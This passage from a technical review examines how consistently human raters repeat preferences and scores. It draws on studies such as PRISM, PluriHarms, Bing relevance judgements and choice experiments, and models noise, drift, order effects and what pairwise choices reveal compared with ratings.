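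A participant who first preferred answer A and later called the two answers about the same counts as not having repeated the preference, so some of the 24 failures may be ties. In the study's main data, 18% of judgements were ties. If that rate held in the retest, about 13 of the 24 failures would be ties and 11 would be reversals. Thirteen is probably an overestimate, since every repeated pair had received a definite preference the first time. If every failure was a reversal, 68% agreement corresponds to a flip rate of 20%. With 13 ties set aside, the flip rate would be about 10%.

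Because of the difference between strong and slight preferences, the researchers developed and tested their reward model on only the 291 pairs with a "much better" choice. The model predicted 72.8% of these choices correctly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes this as approaching the retest figure of 73.9%, as if that were the highest accuracy a model could reach.

A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. An unusual answer on either occasion can prevent a retest match, but a model that always predicts the person's usual answer is wrong only when the one recorded answer is unusual. With retest agreement of 73.9%, and ignoring ties, such a model would be right between 74% and 85% of the time, depending on how evenly the inconsistency is spread across the pairs. There may be a good deal of room for improvement, but 46 comparisons are too few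 to tell how much.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reports a retest that looks remarkably consistent beside these results, though it measured something different. Eight raters used a five-point scale to judge how alike two answers were, first overall and then separately in meaning and in form, with instructions to ignore which answer was better. Each rater saw three pairs a second time, giving 24 repeats for each kind of judgement. They gave exactly the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 19 times for meaning and 18 times for form, and no repeat rating differed from the first by more than one point.

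The delay was also far shorter than three days. Each repeat came at least 12 pairs after the original, in the same round of ratings. Both rounds together took about an hour, so a rater might have seen the same pair again after ten minutes and remembered it.

The repeated ratings suggest that raters agree more closely with themselves than with each other. Two different raters came within one point of each other on 78% of the overall ratings. If raters had been no closer to their own earlier scores than to other people's, about five of the 24 overall repeats would have moved by more than a point, and none did. But with only 24 repeats, the true rate of such changes could still be as high as 12%. The result also doesn't contradict the preference study, since people may be consistent about how similar two answers are but inconsistent about which one they would rather receive.

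### Similar pairs in PRISM and PluriHarms

The harshest conclusions come from an analysis of data that wasn't collected as a retest. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters' responses often don't reflect preferences at all, because of non-attitudes and constructed preferences, among other causes. Raters in ordinary preference datasets almost never see the same item twice, so the researchers looked for near-repeats in two datasets that contain some.

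*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes how 1,500 people talked with language models on topics of their choice and scored the answers. Four models replied to the opening message. The conversation then continued with the model whose answer the person had scored highest, and that model gave two replies to each new message.

The other dataset contains harmfulness scores for prompts alone, without model answers. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They chose prompts that would mostly fall in the disputed middle of the scale.

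Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar the prompts were in meaning, then selected similar pairs that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

Neither percentage is a retest result. In PRISM, nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but an appendix shows that only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the person scored two different answers and may have liked one better. The rate of inconsistency on identical answers would be 65 divided by the number of all pairs with identical answers, including those with similar scores, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't give that number.

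The 19.9% is also hard to reconcile with other figures in the same paper. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold lists 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. The average gap reported for PRISM, 23.7 points, doesn't fit 19.9% either. If four pairs in five differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by almost 60 on average to produce that figure. The larger pool probably includes different answers to the same prompt, of which PRISM has tens of thousands. If so, many of the pairs counted as inconsistent only show people preferring one answer to another, as the task asked them to do.

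### The 44 identical cases

The firmest evidence from PRISM ought to be the 44 pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 89 and 15 to an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt). Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 by what they thought had gone wrong:

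| Kind of content | No real opinion | Opinion formed on the spot | Rater confused or inattentive | Real but unsettled opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and the like | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of taste or judgement | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Political or moral | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores were at least 15 points apart, and they acknowledge that the cases can't show how common each type is. The share that reflects no real opinion, 25 of 44 (57%), therefore can't be applied to feedback in general. The cases also aren't all independent, because three scores from one person can make up to three pairs.

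The neat relation between content and type is less informative than it looks, because the coders used the content to assign the type. They could not observe what raters were thinking, so they asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They thought nobody could have one about a greeting. They therefore counted any large gap between a rater's two scores for a greeting as no real opinion, even if the rater had disliked the chirpy tone on one day and ignored it on another.

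It is also unclear whether these raters were judging on separate occasions. After the opening message, PRISM raters saw two replies from one model, and a model sometimes produces the same reply twice. Such a pair would pass every filter in the appendix, because none requires two separate conversations. One of the 44 cases is a reply to a thank-you that mentions "better investing your money", with scores of 100 and 50. The same person is unlikely to have reached that point in two conversations and received the same words, so the two copies were probably on the screen together. This is again an inference, but different scores for identical texts shown together suggest carelessness or a feeling that the scores ought to differ, and they don't show whether opinions last.

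The greeting is more likely to be a true repeat, because "Hello" is how conversations open. But the rater judged the answer alongside replies from three other models. A plain greeting might get 100 next to a broken reply and 50 next to a warmer one, but the 10 is hard to explain that way.

### Requests with the same meaning

The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% rests on only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by about 90 to 100 people. One researcher compared the wording and judged three pairs to be equivalent and one request to be worse than the other in each of the remaining four. For example, one prompt asked how a school records its pupils' grades, and the other asked what personal details the school keeps. On average, people rated the second 23 points more harmful, which would be reasonable if they thought it more intrusive.

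The appendix makes it possible to separate pairs in which one request was worse from pairs in which the two were equivalent. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 219 cases. In 106 of these, the person rated the worse request as worse, which is not inconsistent. In 31, the person rated the other request as worse. The remaining 82 came from the equivalent pairs and make up 29% of the 281 observations of those pairs. The gap was more than 30 points in 47 of the 82.

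So the better estimate from PluriHarms is 29%, and even that mixes several things. In the first equivalent pair, both prompts asked about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs. Both averaged 6 out of 100, and only 5% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Scores that close to the bottom of the scale left hardly any room for a large gap.

The second pair of prompts asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. For 24% of raters, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points, but the averages were 80 and 65, and occasion noise alone wouldn't produce a shift in one direction. Perhaps the phrase "ignoring alarms" in the first prompt frightened people, which would be an effect of wording. Or perhaps they thought the second prompt, which asked about maximising power output, was a slightly less alarming request, in which case the two prompts weren't equivalent.

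The third pair is the closest thing in the dataset to a retest. Both prompts asked how to take apart an app's code to find its security flaws, but one mentioned a security researcher and the other someone studying the subject. The average scores were 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters (20 people) scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart. Because these differences cancelled out in the averages, they look much more like wavering than a shared response to the wording. However, this is only one pair, and its average scores fall in the part of the scale where people are least sure.

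### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. This is likely to be their most quoted result. Nobody in PluriHarms had rated a prompt twice, so they had to infer each rater's consistency from scores on different prompts. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance of random sets of the same rater's scores. They counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

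But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a rater who notices the differences will give varied scores. Raters with low ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than raters with high ratios, and the ratio and the average score had a correlation of −0.65 across raters. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistent people are more permissive, and they think ordinary noise models handle this lopsided error poorly. The pattern could also arise because strict raters score near the top of the scale, where their scores have less room to vary.

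Suppose that two raters would both repeat every score exactly if asked again. Both give 5 to each of five harmless prompts, and they score five prompts on a harmful theme as follows:

| | Scores on the theme | Variance on the theme | Variance of all ten scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 85, 90, 95, 100, 100 | 42.5 | 2,219 | 0.02 |
| Lenient rater | 35, 50, 65, 80, 95 | 562.5 | 1,250 | 0.45 |

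The lenient rater appears more than 20 times as inconsistent as the other, although neither is inconsistent at all. Dividing by a rater's overall variance is meant to correct for differences in how people use the scale. It helps when someone squeezes all their scores into a narrow band, but not when they squeeze only the harmful end. We can't tell how much of the real correlation arises this way without a true retest of the same raters.

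The 18.6% needs a correction, or at least an explanation. According to the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Out of 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3%. The 18.6% matches the two counts added together, 28 out of 150, which would include the verdicts that changed when the consistent raters were left out. It could also come from dividing by a smaller number of prompts, so this explanation is an inference too.

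Many PluriHarms prompts sit near the middle of the scale, so using any half of the raters would change some verdicts. The half with low ratios is also stricter, so using only its scores will push some borderline prompts over 50, whether or not its members would give the same scores next week.

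## Scalar ratings

A scalar rating is a number or scale point that a rater gives to a single item, such as 7 out of 10 for a chatbot answer. The rater has to form an impression of the answer, recall what the points on the scale mean, and choose the point that fits. Someone who notices a factual error on the second reading will give a lower score because their impression has changed. But a rater whose impression is the same as last month can also give a 6 instead of a 7, because a run of excellent answers has raised their standard for a 7.

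Raters usually round when they choose a point on the scale. Suppose a rater scoring out of 100 uses only multiples of ten. If their impression moves from 71 to 74, they give 70 both times and the change disappears. If it moves from 74 to 76, the score jumps from 70 to 80. Rounding hides most small changes and exaggerates a few, but over many items these effects roughly cancel, so the average size of the change stays about the same.

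Standards drift even among trained raters. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) analysed several hundred thousand scores that judges gave to web pages for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The judges chose from five labels, from "bad" to "perfect", which were converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Average scores varied by hour, from 3.8 points below the overall mean to 2.7 points above it, and were lowest between 2 and 6 in the morning. Neighbouring labels are 25 points apart, so a drop of 3.8 points is equivalent to lowering about 15 in every 100 labels by one step. The effect remained after allowing for different judges working at different hours.

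Scores also rose by about 1.1 points for each hour of work. Meanwhile, judges spent less time on each page and varied their scores less, which Thomas and colleagues attribute to tiredness. Scores went up by about half a point, too, each time a judge saw another page from the same website. If familiarity has the same effect with chatbot answers, raters could give slightly higher scores on a retest just because they have seen the answers before.

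These figures come from different pages scored at different times, so they measure shifts in the average score, not how often a judge changes the score of one page. For the latter, Thomas and colleagues cite earlier work by Scholer and colleagues, in which judges unknowingly received near-identical copies of a document. The judges gave the second copy a different label 15% to 24% of the time, depending on the collection.

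### Session drift

A simple model separates a shift in the rater's standards from the noise in each score:

score = true value + session drift + item noise

The true value here is the rater's own long-run average for the item, which includes the rater's lasting tastes and general generosity. Occasion noise is the sum of session drift, which raises or lowers everything the rater scores in one sitting, and item noise, which is different for every score.

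Suppose a rater's true values are 70 for answer A and 66 for answer B, drift is +3 in a morning session and −4 in a late-night one, and there is no item noise.

| | True value | Both scored in the morning | A scored at night, B in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 70 | 73 | 66 |
| Answer B | 66 | 69 | 69 |
| A minus B | 4 | 4 | −3 |

The drift cancels when the rater scores both answers in the morning, but the worse answer gets the higher score when the rater scores them in different sessions, perhaps weeks apart.

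With realistic item noise, drift matters little when comparing one pair of answers but a lot when comparing averages. If drift has a standard deviation of 3 points and item noise has one of 5, A scores higher than B 71% of the time when the rater scores them in the same session and 69% when not. Now suppose the rater scores 100 answers from each of two chatbots, one of which is better by 4 points on average. Averaging removes almost all the item noise, so the better chatbot is practically certain to win if the rater mixes all the answers together in one session. If the rater scores each chatbot's answers in a separate session, the better chatbot wins only 82% of the time, and scoring more answers would barely raise that figure.

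Something like this happened at Bing in April 2021, when a quality measure that normally moved by about 0.1 points from day to day fell by almost 1.5. The ranking system hadn't changed as far as anyone knew, and the scores returned to normal when the company collected new labels. The fall was concentrated in a few countries and coincided with the start of a major religious festival. Thomas and colleagues suspect that some judges were tired or hungry, though they never interviewed the judges.

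They recommend releasing the work for competing systems at the same time and including some documents in more than one batch. The average change in score on the repeated documents then estimates the drift. Under the assumptions above, with 25 repeats, the estimate of drift between two sessions would have a standard error of 1.4 points, provided the rater doesn't remember the earlier scores.

Drift cancels completely only if it shifts both items' scores by the same amount. A tired rater who scores everything near 75 shrinks the gap between a good answer and a bad one, even within one session.

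### The influence of the previous item

*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found that when online workers rated machine translations with a slider, their scores leaned towards the score of the previous translation. Translations averaged 0.18 standard deviations higher after one with a high score than after one with a low score. This is the opposite of what psychologists call contrast, where an average answer seems worse after an excellent one.

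Among workers who passed the quality checks, this pull was about a third as strong at the end of a batch of 100 translations as at the beginning, perhaps because they had settled on how to use the scale. Similarly, when a Bing judge's first label in a session was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely to be "perfect". Some of that difference would exist without any influence from the first label, because some judges are more generous than others. But the chance of matching the first label also declined over roughly the next ten labels, which a judge's general generosity wouldn't explain.

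The direction of the effect depends on the task. Mathur and colleagues also studied two tasks with only two possible answers, such as judging which of two events happened first. In these tasks, workers tended to switch away from their previous answer, as the asylum judges and loan officers did. When rating the emotions in news headlines, the more accurate workers showed no detectable effect in either direction.

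The pull of the preceding translation on each rating accounts for only about half a percent of the variance in scores, so it explains very little of any worker's inconsistency. It matters more when every worker sees the items in the same order. Averaging 15 workers reduced the difference only from 0.18 to 0.12, because they had all just seen the same good or bad translation. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that averaging can remove the effect.

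### Repeat ratings on a nine-point scale

*Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad) compares rating items with picking the extremes of a small set, and includes a retest of the ratings. Workers scored English words and phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). They scored 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. The second score differed from the first 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points when it did.

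The 1.27-point average covers only the repeats whose scores changed, and 63% didn't change. Averaged over all repeats, the gap was about 0.47 points. A changed score moves by at least one whole point, so an average of 1.27 means that at most 27% of the changes were larger than one point. So at least 90% of the repeat scores were within one point of the original.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that people find it difficult to stay consistent on a rating scale. That seems fair if a one-point difference matters, as it would when choosing between two similar answers. The ratings look much better for ranking thousands of words from nasty to nice, where a typical worker's scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the average of everyone else's.

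Twelve of the 90 phrases were much less stable than the rest, with an average gap of two points or more. In the full set of 3,207 terms, scores were especially scattered for phrases that negate a negative word, such as "nothing wrong". But that scatter is between workers, so it could come from workers interpreting a phrase differently from one another, even if each would interpret it the same way again.

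Inconsistency increased with the time between the two ratings. Fading memory could explain this, and so could session drift, because scores from the same sitting share the same drift and scores from different days don't.

### Exact agreement and the number of points

A rater has more chances to give a different score on a scale with more points. Suppose that a rater's impressions of many answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that each impression varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 5. The rater then reports the impression on a scale that divides this range into equal bands. The rater is equally steady in every row of this table:

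| Points on the scale | Same score both times | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 0.89 |
| 5 | 77% | 0.94 |
| 9 | 57% | 0.96 |
| 101 | 7% | 0.97 |

Adding points to a scale sharply lowers exact agreement between a rater's repeated scores, but it raises their correlation because finer scores lose less of the rater's impression. Agreement percentages from scales with different numbers of points therefore can't be compared directly.

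The eight raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* repeated 67% of their overall similarity scores exactly on a five-point scale, slightly more than the 63% on the nine-point sentiment scale. But their scores changed by an average of a third of a point, or 8% of the scale's four-step range, while the sentiment scores changed by 0.47 points, or 6% of an eight-step range. By this measure, the sentiment raters were steadier despite their lower exact agreement. The tasks and intervals were different, so it would be rash to rank the two groups.

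### How many points to use

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked people to rate the service at a shop or restaurant on 11 scales with different numbers of points, and 129 of them repeated the ratings one to three weeks later. The retest correlation was .88 with two points, .86 with three and .91 with five. It was highest, at .94, with eight and nine points, and fell to .90 with 101.

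The rise up to about seven points is close to what we would expect from the table above, but the drop at 101 is not, since a finer scale should do no harm if the rater is equally steady on all scales. Perhaps people who have to choose between 72 and 75 choose more or less at random. However, people also wrote down a number on the 101-point scale instead of circling one, so the different format may have caused the drop.

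These correlations are also probably higher than they would be for one rater judging many chatbot answers. Each person rated a shop or restaurant of their own choosing, so the correlations reflect differences between people as well as between places. Someone who is generous to every shop would give high ratings both times and help raise the correlation, even if they couldn't consistently tell good service from mediocre.

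An analysis of film ratings supports a similar number of scale points. In *How Many Bits Per Rating*, Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) estimated how many bits of information each rating carries about a person's underlying preference, after removing noise. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A rating carried 0.42 bits on a two-point scale, 0.83 on a six-point scale and 0.81 on a ten-point scale, so the exact choice between roughly six and ten points probably matters little.

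### Sliders

A slider lets the rater choose any position on a line. Most comparisons of sliders with ordinary scales measure agreement between raters, but two people can agree more closely without either becoming more consistent. In *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024), workers rated how positive 100 product reviews were, with ten ratings of each review on each kind of scale. Single-rater reliability was 0.74 for both a slider and a seven-point scale, and 0.64 when workers clicked on a blank line. The slider was the quickest of the three. The study did not retest workers on the same scale, so these figures don't show which scale makes a person's ratings more repeatable.

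Sliders are still used to judge chatbot answers. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people used one to score pairs of answers from PRISM, presented as text or synthetic speech. The slider ran from "terrible" to "perfect" without showing the number, which is meant to stop raters fixing on particular values. This should also make it harder to round to favourite numbers, though people can still favour the middle or the ends of the line.

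The single-rater reliability was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for speech, so about a quarter to a third of the variance came from differences between answers that the raters agreed on. The rest mixes generosity, personal taste and occasion noise, and there was no retest to separate taste from noise. Averaging about nine raters raised the reliability to 0.74 for text and 0.81 for speech. This helps someone who wants the group's opinion, but it removes personal taste along with the noise.

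Broukhim and colleagues found no drift over the 20 pairs that each person scored, but they couldn't have detected a drift as small as the one at Bing. They found that people gave higher scores to whichever answer came second, in both text and speech. Comparing scores within a pair cancels session drift but not this order effect, so they recommend varying which answer comes first.

Some evidence suggests that retest agreement is better with continuous scales, but the scale itself may not be the cause. Graham's *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* reports that quality checks made possible by a continuous scale improved within-rater kappa by up to 0.101. In the later translation data that Mathur and colleagues used, a worker would fail such a check if their scores changed as much between repeats of the same translation as between good and deliberately damaged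 translations. This filtering removes inconsistent workers from the data without making any worker more consistent.

### Labels, examples and rubrics

Example items are meant to save raters from remembering what each point means. Kiritchenko and Mohammad gave workers example words for the two ends and the middle of the scale, and 37% of the repeat scores still changed. The study had no group without examples, so the workers might have been even less consistent without them.

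Nguyen, Kluver and colleagues compared rating interfaces in *Rating support interfaces to improve user experience and recommender accuracy*. One reminded people of an item's characteristics, which should help them form an impression. Another showed examples from their own earlier ratings, so that someone about to give four stars could see what they had given four stars before. The results suggest that the examples made people's ratings more consistent and improved the data.

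If a rater was too generous in the first session, personal examples will encourage them to be too generous in the next. Their scores would become more repeatable without becoming more valid.

A scale point is easier to use when it has an exact meaning. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters sometimes received two identical answers, and they gave the maximum similarity score of 5 in all 16 such judgements in the first round. Anyone can check whether two answers are identical, but each rater has to decide where a label like "very helpful" begins, and may decide differently a week later.

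Rubrics are written rules for awarding scores, meant to settle such questions in advance. Bing's judges read tens of pages of guidelines and examples, passed a test, and had their work audited, but their scores still drifted with the hour and the day. Thomas and colleagues expect people with less training to drift more, which is plausible, but they had no such group to compare. A long rubric also gives raters more to remember. Scholer and colleagues suggested that forgotten guidelines might explain why judges labelled copies of the same document differently, and in some collections the inconsistency grew with time. To measure a rubric's effect, researchers would need to retest similar raters with and without it.

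### Strength and absolute quality

Ratings are inconsistent, but they preserve information that a plain choice between two answers loses. Raters in the study by Broukhim and colleagues gave both scores and choices. Their scores were a median of 34 points apart when they preferred one of two written answers, compared with an average of only about 3 points when they called a tie. Recording only "A beats B" omits the size of the gap, so Broukhim and colleagues recommend keeping the scores where possible.

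The size of a gap can be misleading, however. For spoken answers, the median gap was 20 points instead of 34, so people may use the same slider differently in different settings. Each gap also includes the item noise from both scores. In PluriHarms, a fifth of raters scored two almost equivalent requests more than 30 points apart, which suggests that even a large gap can arise by chance.

Scores also show when both answers are bad. A rater who would score two answers 20 and 15 makes the same choice between them as one who would score them 95 and 90, and the Bradley–Terry model treats the two cases alike. A developer who wants to discard poor answers needs the scores themselves. But drift affects each score, even though it cancels in the difference between two scores from the same session. A developer who discards everything scored below 50 will keep an answer with a true value of 52 if the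 session's drift is +3, but discard it if the drift is −4.

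## Pairwise and best–worst choices

A rater who only has to say which of two answers is better doesn't need to remember what a score of 7 means. But they still have to form an impression of each answer, and impressions vary. The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone based a theory of choice on this variation in 1927. In his theory, an item makes a slightly different impression each time a rater sees it, and the rater chooses the item that makes the stronger impression at that moment.

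In the simplest version, which statisticians call Case V, the two impressions vary independently and by the same amount. If the items' long-run averages are μ_A and μ_B, and each impression has a standard deviation of s, the difference between the impressions has a standard deviation of s√2. The chance of choosing A is then

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic curve instead, with very similar results.

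Suppose a rater's impressions have a standard deviation of 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100:

| True gap between the answers | Flip rate | Same choice on a retest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 39% | 52% |
| 4 | 29% | 59% |
| 10 | 8% | 86% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 99.5% |

The rater is equally steady in every row but almost never flips when one answer is much better. If the true values of the answers have a standard deviation of 10 and the rater compares random pairs, the average flip rate is 15%. The closest quarter of the pairs produces about 64% of the flips, and the closest half produces about 92%.

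Most flips therefore do little harm, since choosing the worse of two answers 2 points apart loses only 2 points. It also follows that retest agreement depends heavily on which pairs the researchers chose. A developer who compares outputs from two versions of the same model will see more flips than one who compares a strong model with a weak one, even with the same raters.

### What cancels and what doesn't

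Session drift doesn't affect a choice, because it moves both impressions by the same amount. The choice also stays the same if a tired rater squeezes everything towards the middle of the scale, as long as the order doesn't change. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, count this as an advantage of choices, because people's tendency to give generous or cautious scores can change over time.

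When a rater compares two answers, errors that affect both impressions similarly partly cancel. A rater who misreads the question, for example, may misjudge both answers in a similar way. If the two impressions have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 2s²(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the flip rate for a 4-point gap falls from 29% to 21%.

A change in how the rater weighs different qualities doesn't cancel out when two answers are compared. Suppose a rater would always give answer A 8 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, and always give answer B 5 and 8. If accuracy counts for 65% of the verdict, A wins by 6.6 to 6.05. If it counts for half, B wins by 6.5 to 6. The choice flips even though all four scores stay the same. The two answers are close overall but have very different strengths, so a researcher who expected flips only between similar answers would not predict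 this one. If A were better on both qualities, no change in the weights could reverse the choice.

The effect of presentation order doesn't cancel either. Suppose the rater in the table favours the left-hand answer by 3 points, and the true gap is 4 points. The rater would choose the better answer 84% of the time when it is on the left and 56% of the time when it is on the right. Agreement on a retest would average 62% with the same layout and 54% with the sides swapped. Without the left-hand preference, it would be 59% in both cases.

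Language models' preferences can also depend on the order of the responses. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge every pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its preference flipped. This prevents position from deciding the label, but the ties then include both pairs of equally good responses and pairs where the model chose by position.

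Lapses of attention are easiest to detect on obvious pairs. If a rater answers at random on 6% of pairs, the flip rate rises from 0.2% to 3.2% for a 20-point gap but hardly changes for a 2-point gap. Repeating some pairs in which one answer is clearly bad is therefore a good way to estimate how often raters click without reading.

### Ties, strength and circular choices

Many raters can also declare a tie. In Thurstone's terms, they do so when the difference between their two impressions is smaller than some threshold. If the true gap is 4 points and the threshold is 3, the rater above would choose the better answer 56% of the time, choose the worse one 16% of the time and call a tie 28% of the time.

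If ties are allowed, outright reversals on a retest would fall from 41% of pairs to 18%, because many of them would become a choice followed by a tie. Exact agreement would also fall, from 59% to 42%, as it does when a scale gains points. The rater also has to remember how small a difference counts as a tie, and that threshold can drift, as the meaning of a 7 can on a rating scale.

A scale with "slightly better" and "much better" adds another threshold. People repeated strong preferences between chatbot answers more often than slight ones, as this account predicts, because noise is less likely to reverse a larger gap. But noise can still produce a strong preference when the real difference is small. If "much better" means a felt difference of more than 15 points, the rater would choose it about 6% of the time for an answer that is really only 4 points better.

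Circular choices offer a check on consistency without a retest, though Amidei's warning about forced choices applies. A rater with a flip rate of 20% on each of three pairs would produce a circle only 16% of the time, compared with 25% for someone tossing a coin. Larger sets are more informative. If a rater compares every pair in a set of n items, the number of circles is

n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

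where w is the number of times an item wins and the sum runs over the items. With five items there are ten possible trios. A perfectly orderly rater gives the items 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, which makes no circles. Wins of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 make three circles, slightly more than the 2.5 that coin tosses would produce on average.

This count of circular choices can't detect a change between sessions, because someone who favours accuracy on Monday and clarity on Thursday may make no circular choices on either day.

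### Retests from choice experiments

Economists have repeated choice questions much more often than people who train language models have. In a choice experiment, people choose between options described by a few features, usually including a price, and economists use the choices to estimate how much people value each feature. The studies below asked the same people the same questions again, so they measured how consistent each person was.

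Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, interviewed 172 people in central Germany twice by telephone, eleven months apart. Each person answered five questions about wind power, choosing between a free programme and two that would add a monthly charge to electricity bills in return for restrictions such as keeping turbines farther from homes. Liebe and colleagues also review three health studies with two options per question. In a Swiss study, Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, asked people six questions about removing traces of chemicals from rivers and lakes, each offering two policies and an option to change nothing.

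| Subject | Options | Interval | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of knee injuries | 2 | Immediate | 86% |
| Treatment of knee injuries | 2 | Two weeks | 86% |
| Social services for older people | 2 | 11 to 60 days | 82% |
| Arthritis medicine | 2 | Four months | 76%, then 87% in a third interview |
| Chemicals in water | 3 | Same survey | 80% |
| Chemicals in water | 3 | 6 months | 63% |
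| Chemicals in water | 3 | 24 months | 59% |
| Wind power | 3 | 11 months | 59% |

In *Temporal stability of preferences and willingness to pay for natural areas*, Schaafsma, Brouwer and colleagues (2014) gave people the same choices over the internet a year apart. Brouwer and colleagues report that people picked the same option 57% of the time.

The environmental figures look much worse than the health figures, partly because people are less likely to repeat a choice by chance when they have three options. For wind power, kappa was 0.38. Also, many of the changes were between the two programmes that cost money. If we count only whether people chose to pay, they gave the same answer 75% of the time. For the health studies, agreement of 76% to 87% corresponds to a flip rate of 7% to 14% if all questions were equally hard.

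Agreement in the Swiss study fell from 80% within one survey to 63% after six months, but only to 59% after two years. A steady change of opinion would have produced a larger drop between six months and two years. Most of the early drop probably came from people forgetting their first answers, though their circumstances and moods also vary more over six months than within one sitting. Within the survey, people repeated their choice 82% of the time when the question reappeared fourth and 75% when it reappeared seventh.

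Liebe and colleagues checked whether participants had really changed their minds, since 58% had dealt with the subject of wind power between the interviews and a financial crisis had begun. Neither was noticeably related to how many choices people repeated. Overall, the changes showed no clear direction, as we would expect from occasion noise. But a statistical model of the choices did detect a difference in preferences between the two interviews, so noise may not explain all the changes.

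People differed a great deal in how consistently they chose. In the wind power study, 20% repeated all five choices and 6% repeated none. If everyone had had the same 59% chance of repeating each choice, only 7% would have repeated all five and 1% none. Either some people are much more consistent than others or some received much harder questions.

The Swiss results give some support to Thurstone's account. People were more likely to repeat choices they had felt certain about. After six months, they were also more likely to repeat a choice when the features of the two policies differed more, but after two years they were not. The measure of difference was crude, because it added up the features without allowing for how much each person cared about them.

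These percentages probably understate how consistent people would be with ordinary pairs, because economists design the options to force a trade-off, such as a cleaner river against a higher bill. People would repeat obvious choices more consistently. But a list of four or five features is quick to read, whereas someone comparing two long chatbot answers may notice an error on one occasion and miss it on the other.

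### How much information a choice carries

A choice between two items may contain less noise than two scores if comparing is easier than scoring. Anyone can turn two scores into a choice by checking which is higher. Shah and colleagues point out that concluding from this that scores are more informative assumes people choose by scoring both items in their heads and comparing the results.

We can calculate how much less noise a choice needs. Suppose each rating has an error variance of σ². Subtracting one rating from the other estimates the true gap with a variance of 2σ². Statisticians measure the information in an estimate as one divided by its variance, so here it is 1/(2σ²).

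Now suppose a rater making a choice senses the difference with an error variance of τ² but reports only which answer is ahead. If δ is the true gap, the chance of choosing A is p = Φ(δ/τ). The information in a yes-or-no answer is

(slope of p as δ changes)² / (p(1 − p))

At a tie, p is 1/2 and the slope is 1/(τ√(2π)), so the information from a choice is 2/(πτ²). If the rater reported the sensed difference itself, the information would be 1/τ². The choice therefore keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information.

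The choice is more informative than the pair of ratings if 2/(πτ²) is greater than 1/(2σ²), that is, if τ² is less than 4σ²/π, or about 1.27σ². If raters chose only by scoring each item silently and subtracting one score from the other, τ² would be 2σ² and the ratings would be more informative. For a single choice to be more informative than two ratings, comparing the items directly has to reduce that variance by at least 36%.

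This calculation leaves out the time each format takes. If a choice takes less than 64% of the time needed for two ratings, it yields more information per minute than the ratings near a tie, even when τ² is 2σ². Raters have to read both answers in either format, so the saving is probably small for long answers.

Choices also become less informative as the gap grows. When the true gap equals τ, a choice keeps 44% of the information in the sensed difference, and at twice τ it keeps 13%. If a rater picks the same answer all hundred times, we know that the gap is large but can't estimate its size.

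Shah and colleagues prove a more general result for many items. The best achievable error falls with the number of labels and rises with the number of items, at the same rates for both formats. Which format is better therefore depends on the noise in each and the range of quality, not on the number of labels or items. Their bounds are too loose to determine exactly where one format becomes better than the other.

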